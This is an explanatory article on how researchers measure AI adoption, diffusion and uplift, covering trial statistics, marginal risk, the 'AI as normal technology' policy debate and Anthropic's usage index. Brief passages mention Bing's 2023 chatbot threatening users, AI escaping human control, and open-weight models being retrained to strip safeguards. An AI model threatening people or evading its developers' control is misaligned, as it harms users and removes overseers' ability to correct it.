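# Measuring AI adoption, diffusion and real-world uplift: the proposals, the results and the question of early warning

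## Adoption, diffusion and uplift, and how each is measured

Researchers disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is. Some expect advanced systems to help attackers build weapons, or to escape human control. Others expect AI to spread slowly and to cause the sorts of harm that earlier technologies caused. Some of the dispute depends on facts that can be measured now: how many people use AI, what they do with it, and how much better it makes them at a given task, such as drafting a contract or breaking into a network. Measurements made today will not settle the part about future systems.

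Skeptics of the catastrophic forecasts and AI safety researchers both want those facts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt the forecasts, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists judging real-world capability from laboratory tests as one of the safety field's persistent difficulties.

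### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a woman at home gets a sudden, violent headache and asks a chatbot whether to lie down, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, built an experiment around decisions like hers.

A chatbot runs on a model, the trained program that produces its answers. Developers score models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. In medicine, the questions often come from licensing exams. A high score shows that the model can answer correctly when given a complete, well-written question.

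She can't use a model directly, though. Somebody has to build an app around it, decide whether the app should ask follow-up questions, and get it onto her phone. Narayanan and Kapoor call developing new AI methods "invention" and developing usable products "innovation". They separate the two because rapid progress in methods doesn't guarantee equally rapid progress in products.

Adoption is the share of people or organisations that use AI, or that use it at a stated frequency. If a survey asks only whether people have ever consulted a chatbot about their health, someone who did so once counts the same as someone who does so every morning. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want measures of adoption to include intensity, meaning hours of use.

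Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, changing how work is done, usually long after the invention. In the headache case, clinics would reorganise their phone lines and appointments because most patients had already talked to a chatbot, and there would perhaps be new law on who is liable for bad advice. Electricity is the standard precedent. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which took decades.

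None of this shows whether the woman made a better decision than she would have made without AI. That is a question about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they already have, such as web search.

Which of these quantities matter depends on the question. Economic gains add up across users, so an economist needs adoption, intensity and uplift together. A biological attack needs only one capable group, so the risk depends on the uplift to a handful of people and hardly at all on the share of the public that uses chatbots.

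### Why a high score can bring little uplift

As a formula, uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = average result of people with AI − average result of similar people without it

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because the measured effect can be zero or negative. Some safety researchers use "uplift" only for help to people who mean harm, while others use it for any gain in human performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the neutral term "treatment effect" instead.

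A benchmark score measures how the model performs alone, on questions in which an expert has already included the relevant facts, so it contains neither of the two averages in the formula. The woman with the headache doesn't know which facts are relevant, and she may leave out that the pain came on within seconds. The model may misread what she does write. Or it may list several possible conditions, including the right one, and she may pick another. Bean and colleagues looked for each of these failures in the transcripts of their participants' conversations.

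The losses at each step multiply, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the model gets the right answer 90% of the time from a complete description, three in four users give a good enough description, and three in four of those who then receive the right answer act on it. If a failure at any step spoils the outcome, about half of users make the right choice (0.90 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.51). If 44% of people would choose correctly with just a search engine and common sense, the uplift from the model is about seven percentage points. The uplift would be the same even if a doctor scored below 90% on the same questions.

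Another reason for the gap is that a test may not measure what people take it to measure, a problem Narayanan and Kapoor discuss as one of construct validity. Their example is the bar exam, which depends heavily on legal knowledge that language models are good at retrieving, and only lightly on the judgement that legal practice requires. They think the tasks that are easiest to score automatically are the least typical of professional work.

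The gap may not be permanent. People learn to write better questions, and product designers learn to make the chatbot ask about the onset of the pain. An AI agent that carries out a whole task by itself removes the human steps, so the model's own score becomes a better guide to real-world results.

### How a randomised trial works

A randomised controlled trial measures uplift by assigning people at random to receive the AI or not. Simply comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't fails because the two groups differ in other ways. Chatbot users may be younger, better educated or more worried about their health, and any of these could explain a difference in the groups' decisions.

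Researchers begin by writing down who may take part. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, stresses that this choice limits whom the result applies to. A headache trial can use a sample of ordinary adults. Recruiting for a misuse trial is much harder, because researchers can't recruit actual terrorists. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 specialists in such trials, describe how researchers use students or professionals instead, whose motives and constraints differ from those of a real attacker.

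Participants are then randomly assigned to two groups. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. One group gets the AI and the other is the control group. Researchers must decide what the control group may use, because uplift is always measured relative to that choice. Bean and colleagues let theirs use whatever they would normally use at home. In safety tests for chemical and biological risks, the control group often gets basic internet access, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests. Internet access used to give a clean comparison, but search engines now put AI-written answers in their results. Control participants can also open a chatbot at home in the evening, whereas patients in a drug trial can't usually get the drug so easily.

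Before anyone takes part, the researchers fix the outcome they will judge the trial by. In the medical experiment, three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Fixing the outcome early keeps researchers from measuring many outcomes and then picking one that looks significant. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, has about a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect" when the AI does nothing (1 − 0.95²⁰). Plans sometimes have to change during a trial, and *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the 30-item checklist that goes with the medical guide, is meant to get researchers to report such changes.

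In the last step, analysts normally compare everyone in the AI group, including people who never opened the chatbot, with everyone in the control group. This measures the effect of offering AI. If the offer raises the share of correct decisions by six percentage points and only half the group used the chatbot, the effect on those who used it was about 12 points, provided that the offer had no effect on those who didn't and that nobody in the control group used a chatbot.

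Even a careful trial has weaknesses. Participants know they are talking to an AI, so there is no equivalent of a placebo, and their expectations may change how hard they work. A company may also update the model during the trial without announcing it. The result applies only to the model, people, task and period studied. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that readers confuse how well people use AI for a task now with how well they would use the same model after a few years of practice. Safety decisions usually depend on that later skill, which a trial doesn't measure.

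### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Return to the invented figures. Each group has 100 people; 50 choose correctly with the chatbot and 44 without it. The estimated uplift is six percentage points, but another 200 people would have given a somewhat different number. The standard error, a measure of that chance variation, is

√(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.44 × 0.56/100) ≈ 0.07, or seven points.

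A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of roughly −8 to +20 points. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, describe such a range as the effect sizes most compatible with the data, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. The 95% is the share of intervals calculated this way that would contain the true value over many valid studies, not the probability that this particular interval does.

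The P value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the chatbot made no difference and every other assumption were correct. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when P is 0.05 or less, which in a simple comparison like this one means that the 95% interval excludes zero. In the example P is about 0.4, so the trial found no statistically significant difference.

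The chatbot's estimated uplift is six points. Because zero and 12 are equally far from that estimate, the data fit an uplift of 12 points as well as they fit none, so it would be wrong to report that the chatbot made no difference. Greenland and colleagues warn that noise in small studies can hide even a large effect.

Showing that an effect is absent, or too small to matter, takes more than a non-significant result. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends choosing in advance the smallest effect that would be important and then checking whether the confidence interval rules it out. If that effect is five percentage points, the trial above can't rule it out, because its interval reaches 20. Suppose a larger trial had 2,000 people in each group, and 44.5% chose correctly with the chatbot and 44% without it. The interval would run from about −2.6 to +3.6 points, which excludes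 an uplift of five. Neither trial's result is statistically significant, but only the larger trial supports the conclusion that any uplift is too small to matter. Reassurance from a misuse trial therefore depends mainly on the upper end of the interval.

Even a tight interval around zero describes only the average effect. A few participants may have gained a great deal while others lost a little, and those few matter most when the concern is a rare attacker.

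### The other instruments

Trials are expensive, and they can't show how many people use AI in the first place. Researchers draw on five main kinds of evidence:

- A usage index is a regular publication of statistics on how people use an AI product, drawn from the product's logs.
- A survey asks people or firms whether they use AI, how often and for what.
- A trial compares people who have AI with similar people who don't.
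- An incident report describes a particular case of misuse or failure after it has happened.
- Inside access lets an outside assessor study a company's staff, records or unreleased models.

Logs and surveys can show that AI use is correlated with some outcome, but not that one caused the other. For example, a company's logs might contain a million questions about headaches but no information about what the people who asked them would have done without the chatbot.

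### Marginal risk and open-weight models

Uplift is closely related to marginal risk, a term used in policy debates for the risk a model adds beyond what is already possible with existing tools and models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around marginal risk because warnings about misuse often left out this comparison. If a chatbot explains how to write a scam email, but a web search turns up the same advice in a minute, the chatbot's marginal risk is small, however alarming its answer looks. Marginal risk depends on uplift and on other factors, including how many people would try and how well existing defences would stop them.

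Measured uplift depends on the baseline, which can shift with each new model. If the first of ten successive models gives an attacker three points more help than web search alone, and each later model adds three more, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but the tenth gives 30 points more than web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point: small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large rise in total risk. A sensible study would report both comparisons.

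Kapoor and colleagues devised their framework for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, often without the training data or code. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, avoid sending sensitive records to another company, and adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, so they think the danger from frontier models comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

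Open weights let researchers keep an exact copy of a model, so nobody can change it in the middle of their trial. But the developer no longer sees what users do with it. Companies that host open models for customers know which ones they are running, but a model on a private machine leaves no log with anyone. A usage index compiled from one company's chat logs will miss all of this use.

An open release also can't be undone once people have copied the weights, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or block an account. If researchers find a month after an open release that the model gives attackers a large uplift, the finding can still help defenders prepare, but it comes too late for the company to withhold the model.

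## The skeptics' proposal to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal

Narayanan and Kapoor made their proposal in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades and under human control. Calling AI "normal" doesn't mean its effects are predictable. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), points out that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted did not happen. They think governments that can't foresee the harms should get better at seeing what is happening now and at coping with shocks.

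### Why forecasts and compromises don't settle it

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts with the slow diffusion of AI, especially in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis. They expect problems like this to keep adoption slow in these areas.

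Everyday use is more widespread but light. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and people who expect rapid change see a boom in the same kind of data. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that each camp seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as more evidence comes out. They take this as a sign that the field is bad at measuring even what is happening now.

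But slow diffusion offers little protection against attackers. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it relies on a new tool, while a criminal can start using a model the day it comes out. The two authors accept this in a second Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares.

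Governments often assess risks by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how bad it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor think this fails for AI catastrophes because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the deck. For AI catastrophes there is no record of similar events and no precise model, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

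Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and that a law would prevent it but do five units of harm itself. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% expects the law to prevent one unit of harm and thinks it isn't worthwhile. Another, who puts the risk at 10%, expects it to prevent 100 units and thinks it is. Their conclusions differ only because their risk estimates do, so neither learns anything new from the calculation.

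However, a government that refuses to name a probability must still decide whether to pass the law, and if it rejects the law, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor respond partly with an argument about legitimacy, that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some of the uncertainty can be reduced. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and further measurements settled the question. But a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects events that haven't happened yet, so more observation won't reduce that uncertainty much. They put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, in the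 same class as the asteroid. The true risk may be zero, and research could help show whether it is.

This comparison may be too hopeful, because astronomers agreed on what to measure and how to interpret it, and people who disagree about AI mostly don't. The essay itself says experts are unlikely to reach consensus.

Compromises between the camps often fail too. Keeping the most powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but if AI is a normal technology, the same policy would mainly concentrate power in a few companies. Open models would help spread power and defences if AI is normal, but could release an uncontrollable system if it becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for robust policies, which help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions are wrong. Their leading examples are gathering evidence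 and transparency.

### What they want governments to do

In one of the skeptics' examples, a criminal who wants to break into a company uses AI to search social media for employees, write each of them a personal email and then exploit the accounts of those who give up their passwords. No single step looks malicious, and the request for a persuasive email could just as well come from a marketing team. A capability test can show that a model writes convincing emails, but it can't provide the missing evidence about how many criminals use the model or whether spam filters catch what they send.

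Narayanan and Kapoor would first fund research on questions downstream of capability. They complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how threat actors, such as criminals and terrorists, actually use AI. The AI Incident Database helps, but it draws on news reports, so a phishing campaign that succeeds quietly may never appear in it. They would also fund reviews of existing evidence and adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree carry out a study together. They think compromise works here because a government can fund both this work and research on dangerous capabilities.

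A research grant can't make a company open its records. For that, governments may need evidence-seeking policies, meaning rules whose main purpose is to produce information about AI use, risks and failures. The essay points to several models for such rules:

- The authors' own 2023 proposal would have the makers of generative AI publish transparency reports.
- A 2020 US executive order has federal agencies list the ways they use AI.
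- In 2021 the US Copyright Office widened the rights of researchers who probe software for security flaws.

In *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, considers three ways outsiders could learn what people do with AI: users donate their own data, companies publish reports, or companies share data directly with researchers. People who donate their chats may not be typical users, a company can pick flattering statistics for its report, and direct sharing exposes private conversations to strangers.

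Most existing transparency is voluntary. In comments on a draft report for California, CDT (2025) noted that companies use different methods to test for the same danger, which makes their results hard to compare. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommends that the state require companies to publish information about their systems, under clear standards that policymakers develop.

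Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to tell researchers which evidence they would find useful. Several policymakers and advisory bodies have already done so by endorsing marginal risk as the way to judge open-weight models. A researcher studying AI-written phishing emails therefore knows to compare them with emails that people wrote without AI.

Their most far-reaching suggestion is to judge every AI policy partly by how much it would help people learn about AI, alongside its benefits and risks. This criterion can favour open-weight models, which make independent research easier, or closed models, which make it easier to monitor how people use them. A ban would usually score badly, because nobody can observe how a banned product behaves in use. The same reasoning could favour allowing a risky product, so the criterion can only be one consideration among several.

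Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, assigns a measure to each stage of a technology's spread: benchmarks for new methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the later changes in firms and institutions. These measures work well for office software but less well for crime, because attackers don't answer surveys and productivity statistics don't count their output. Only uplift studies could reveal much about attackers, and even those use stand-ins for them.

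### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor favour a policy of resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb shocks and limit harm. They reject nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as export controls, licences or a ban on open-weight models. To counter phishing, nonproliferation would try to keep capable models away from criminals, while resilience would mean better email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and employees who know what to look for.

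They describe three groups of resilience measures as "no regret" policies, because these would help whatever AI turns out to be:

- Societies can protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Governments can build the capacity to respond. This includes research on risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical experts in government, international cooperation and better public understanding of AI.
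- Governments and companies can prepare for particular dangers. Here the essay lists early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, requirements to report adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.

Narayanan and Kapoor are working on an early warning system of their own. Their Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) compares AI agents on benchmarks. In the guide, they say they plan to develop it to flag when agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large real-world effects in a given field. They stress that crossing a threshold may not be enough to produce those effects.

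The skeptics also support promoting open models, competition between companies and a variety of regulators. These measures would add resilience if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligence harder to control. The skeptics would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. This works only if the evidence arrives in time, which for an open-weight model means before its release.

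The skeptics argue that nonproliferation would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore a licensing rule. They also think it would do damage. If many products depended on one model, a flaw in it would expose all of them, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s, and fewer outside researchers would have the access they need to find the flaw.

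In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also contrast AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, so they think restrictions can gain only that much time. Their favourite precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. Such tools have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, yet they became a mainstay of defence.

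Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this history includes some bad years. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. Many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and the two researchers accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run.

A delay of a few months could matter a lot to a hospital that needs to fix its network. *Converging Risks*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while building resilience. It also warns against using resilience as an excuse to ignore preventable risks upstream. But delay is only useful if defenders learn what to fix. Anthropic gave defenders early access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing, to help them find security flaws before attackers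 did. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that such an arrangement works only if government agencies share threat information quickly, and proposes a central federal hub for sharing it.

### Where the other camp agrees

*AI 2027*, which came out in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, is a scenario in which AI matches top human experts at virtually everything by 2027. In July 2025 members of both writing teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years, but didn't find any. That November Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in *Asterisk* magazine.

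The two groups agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should check the systems, and that governments need the expertise to track AI's capabilities and diffusion. They also agree that the skeptics' view of AI as a normal technology will have been proved wrong if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything people can. They are working together on metrics that would show earlier whether this will happen.

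The two sides have different dangers in mind, though. *AI 2027* warns that AI companies will automate their own research and then improve their systems very quickly, perhaps in secret. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the same side, expects this self-improvement loop to begin in two to ten years. If that is right, a survey of how many offices use chatbots would give almost no warning, because the useful evidence would be inside the AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside obstacles to slow any such loop, although they concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does start improving itself.

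So both camps could support the same reporting law but want different information in the reports. The joint statement partly addresses this difference by asking companies to quickly publish capability trends, safety incidents and test results.

*Radical Optionality* reaches a similar conclusion from premises closer to those of *AI 2027*. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years, but that how it would do so is profoundly uncertain. It therefore advises governments to build up their institutions now, to keep a broad range of responses open.

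### The objection that demanding evidence causes delay

Some researchers say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Measures taken early may be useless or unnecessary, but harm may occur while policymakers wait for stronger evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that calls for "evidence-based" policy make policymakers more likely to wait, and that this suits the companies that regulation would affect.

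Casper and colleagues count Narayanan and Kapoor among the people making such calls, and quote the pair's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which dismisses estimates of the probability of catastrophe as not meaningful. They also cite *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. It proposes requiring strong evidence of the risk for any policy that involves a heavy commitment, and sets milestones such as research on the marginal risk of each danger. Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. They add that five of the 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose. A later note on the article says only that several authors have unlisted affiliations.

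Their more important complaint is that the existing evidence is biased. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that sometimes threatened its users. The company patched the problem but never published a report on its cause, so other developers couldn't learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily catch a model making an openly hostile remark about a group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is much more difficult to detect.

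A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record. Casper and colleagues also cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence.

The reply is that a government can seek evidence without waiting for somebody else to produce proof. It can pass a reporting law this year, while it is still unsure how serious the risk is. Casper and colleagues also want governments to seek evidence. They say the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study AI risks, and they set out 15 goals for doing so. By their count, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, the UK and the US all have substantial room to do more. Their paper criticised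 Narayanan and Kapoor, who nonetheless credited it two months later when they used the phrase "evidence-seeking policies".

This answers the objection for reporting rules and research, but it doesn't settle what governments should do before the results come in. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that restricting companies because of expected harm isn't always wrong, but needs a stronger justification than responding to harm that has already happened. Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof leaves the public exposed to the risks that are hardest to study.

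One way to narrow the disagreement is to decide in advance how to respond to a given result. For example, a government could announce that if an uplift trial shows that a model helps novices by more than a stated amount, the developer must add safeguards before release. People can accept this rule whether they expect that result next year or never. Deciding in advance would also show whether a call for more research is sincere, since a company that is only stalling won't want to name the result that would change its mind.

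Evidence-seeking policies are subject to the same biases. A company required to publish a report can still choose its own methods unless the law specifies them, and the first attack of a new kind will have no precedent in usage data.

### What governments have done so far

By the skeptics' own account, the United States has done very little to act on the proposal. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency requirements, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. The closest example they cited was a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report some serious incidents, though LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* finds important limits to that duty.

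Governments do pay for some evidence. The UK has had a state institute for testing advanced models since 2023, and the US has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But model testing doesn't show how criminals use the models, and it is close to the capability research that Narayanan and Kapoor think already gets most of the attention.

In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues have since asked universities, nonprofits and governments to run independent "open-world evaluations", which test AI on long, realistic tasks that don't fit into a benchmark. They examined one such experiment by Google, which announced in May 2026 that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The "single prompt" had ended up thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the agents' logs, so nobody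 outside the company could check whether the agents had copied an existing system.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the federal government has not acted because resilience requires Congress to find money, agencies to work together, and thousands of hospitals and local offices to improve their defences. Restricting a handful of AI companies is easier, they argue, because the president can do it alone and the burden falls on firms that many voters already blame. An article in *Lawfare*, written after the release of Mythos, warns that if the administration doesn't build up its technical staff and society's defences before the next jump in capabilities, it may have to choose between a crackdown and living with the model.

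## Usage indices built from company chat logs

AI companies' product logs already contain much of the evidence on AI use that Narayanan and Kapoor want. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published statistics from its logs since February 2025 as the Anthropic Economic Index. The sixth edition came out in June 2026. The index mainly covers people who chat on Claude.ai, and businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude through an application programming interface (API).

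### From a conversation to a percentage

People can't read a million conversations, and most users wouldn't want a stranger reading theirs, so Anthropic has Claude read them instead. For example, a user might have asked Claude to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page, and Claude would later read that conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic uses for this, which it renamed from Clio to Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

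1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations, which may include this one. For the January 2026 edition it took a million from Claude.ai and a million API transcripts, all from 13 to 20 November 2025.
2. Claude answers a fixed list of questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants done. It also matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. The checkout bug would go under modifying software to correct errors.
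3. A program groups conversations whose summaries have similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and description for each group.
4. The program drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example. Claude then checks the remaining descriptions and removes those that contain private details.
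5. Anthropic publishes the totals, so the shop's bug becomes part of a percentage.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test covered only topics, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 94% figure doesn't apply when Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's feelings.

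### The five measures of January 2026

A count of tasks shows what people use Claude for, but not how hard the tasks are or whether Claude does them well. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) therefore added five measures.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Average on Claude.ai, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | How long a competent professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
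| Skill | Years of schooling needed to understand the user's request | 12.2 years |
| Purpose | Whether the task is work, coursework or personal | 46%, 19% and 35% |
| Autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

Some measures have several parts. For complexity, Claude also estimates how long the task took with its help, and for skill, it also estimates whether the user could have done the task alone. Anthropic's researchers compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of conversations whose users had given permission. They call the measures accurate in direction but not exact.

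By these estimates, a task that would take a professional three hours takes about 15 minutes with Claude, a roughly 12-fold speedup. Claude estimated both times, and no control group did the same tasks without Claude, so this isn't uplift as a trial would measure it.

Claude also judges its own success from the transcript alone. If the woman with the headache thanks the chatbot and closes the window, the conversation looks successful even if she never calls the ambulance she needs. The API figure is lower, at 49%, perhaps partly because each API transcript contains a single request and reply, so Claude may be judging a half-finished task.

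Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Anthropic's summary of the January 2026 report compares METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about two hours, with the company's own figures of around 3.5 hours on the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai. METR sets every model the same tasks, whereas Claude's users bring tasks they expect it to complete, split them into steps and correct mistakes along the way, so the 19 hours partly reflects their judgement.

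Productivity estimates can depend heavily on the measure of task success. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth. Accounting for failed tasks lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data.

### What changed from one edition to the next

The ten most common tasks made up 24% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025, up from 21% in January 2025. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, were about a third of conversations on Claude.ai and nearly half of API traffic. Anthropic (2026) found in *Learning curves*, the March edition, that the top ten tasks' share had fallen to 19% by February 2026. Coding was moving to the API, and new users were asking about sport, products and home repairs. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations while coursework fell from 19%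 to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

The figures on delegation are more relevant to safety, and harder to interpret. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Three months later it had fallen to 32%. Automation, a broader category that also includes tasks where the user only passes back feedback, fell from 49% to 45% over those three months.

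Anthropic suggests that new product features encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. But it had also switched to a newer Claude model to label the conversations. When Appel and colleagues relabelled their August data with an older model, they measured automation at 45% instead of 49%, a gap as large as the later fall. Anthropic says that changing the labelling model tends to have modest effects. Labelling the November conversations with the August model as well would show how much of the fall was real.

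Estimates of how fast use is spreading are unstable too. The January edition compared each US state's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population, and projected that the states would reach equal use per person in two to five years. That would be about ten times faster than important technologies spread in the 20th century. Three more months of data lengthened the projection to five to nine years. Across countries, use became slightly more concentrated. Even equal use in every state wouldn't show that firms had reorganised their work around Claude, because the index measures only adoption of one product.

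The March edition also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about five percentage points higher. The gap was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task, and four after it also allowed for differences such as country and choice of model. Practice may explain this, but people who got little from Claude may also have stopped using it and dropped out of the data.

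For the June edition, *Cadences*, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling. In the new data, requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m., and conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic also began recording what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

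People left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, than in ordinary chat or Cowork, another Anthropic agent product. This was true for 26 of the 31 kinds of output Anthropic compared. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single human instruction in Claude Code. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. The gap remained among sessions using the same model, so a new product can change how much people delegate even if the model's abilities stay the same.

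Because logs don't show what users expect or fear, Anthropic added a survey in April 2026 and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their job. Those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. Unlike the samples in the official surveys, this one isn't representative. Only 12% of respondents were women, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

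Anthropic has since published narrower studies. One, from November 2026, examined 207,049 research sessions and found that about a third were for data analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. The scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, so heavy use of AI for a task doesn't mean that the task is what limits the work.

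### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, covers a much larger product but is older. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the study reported that by July 2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users and 18 billion messages a week, with more than 70% of messages unrelated to work. Those users were about 10% of the world's adults, according to Harvard (2025), where one of the study's authors works. Adults aged 25 or under sent nearly half the messages, and the study excluded minors.

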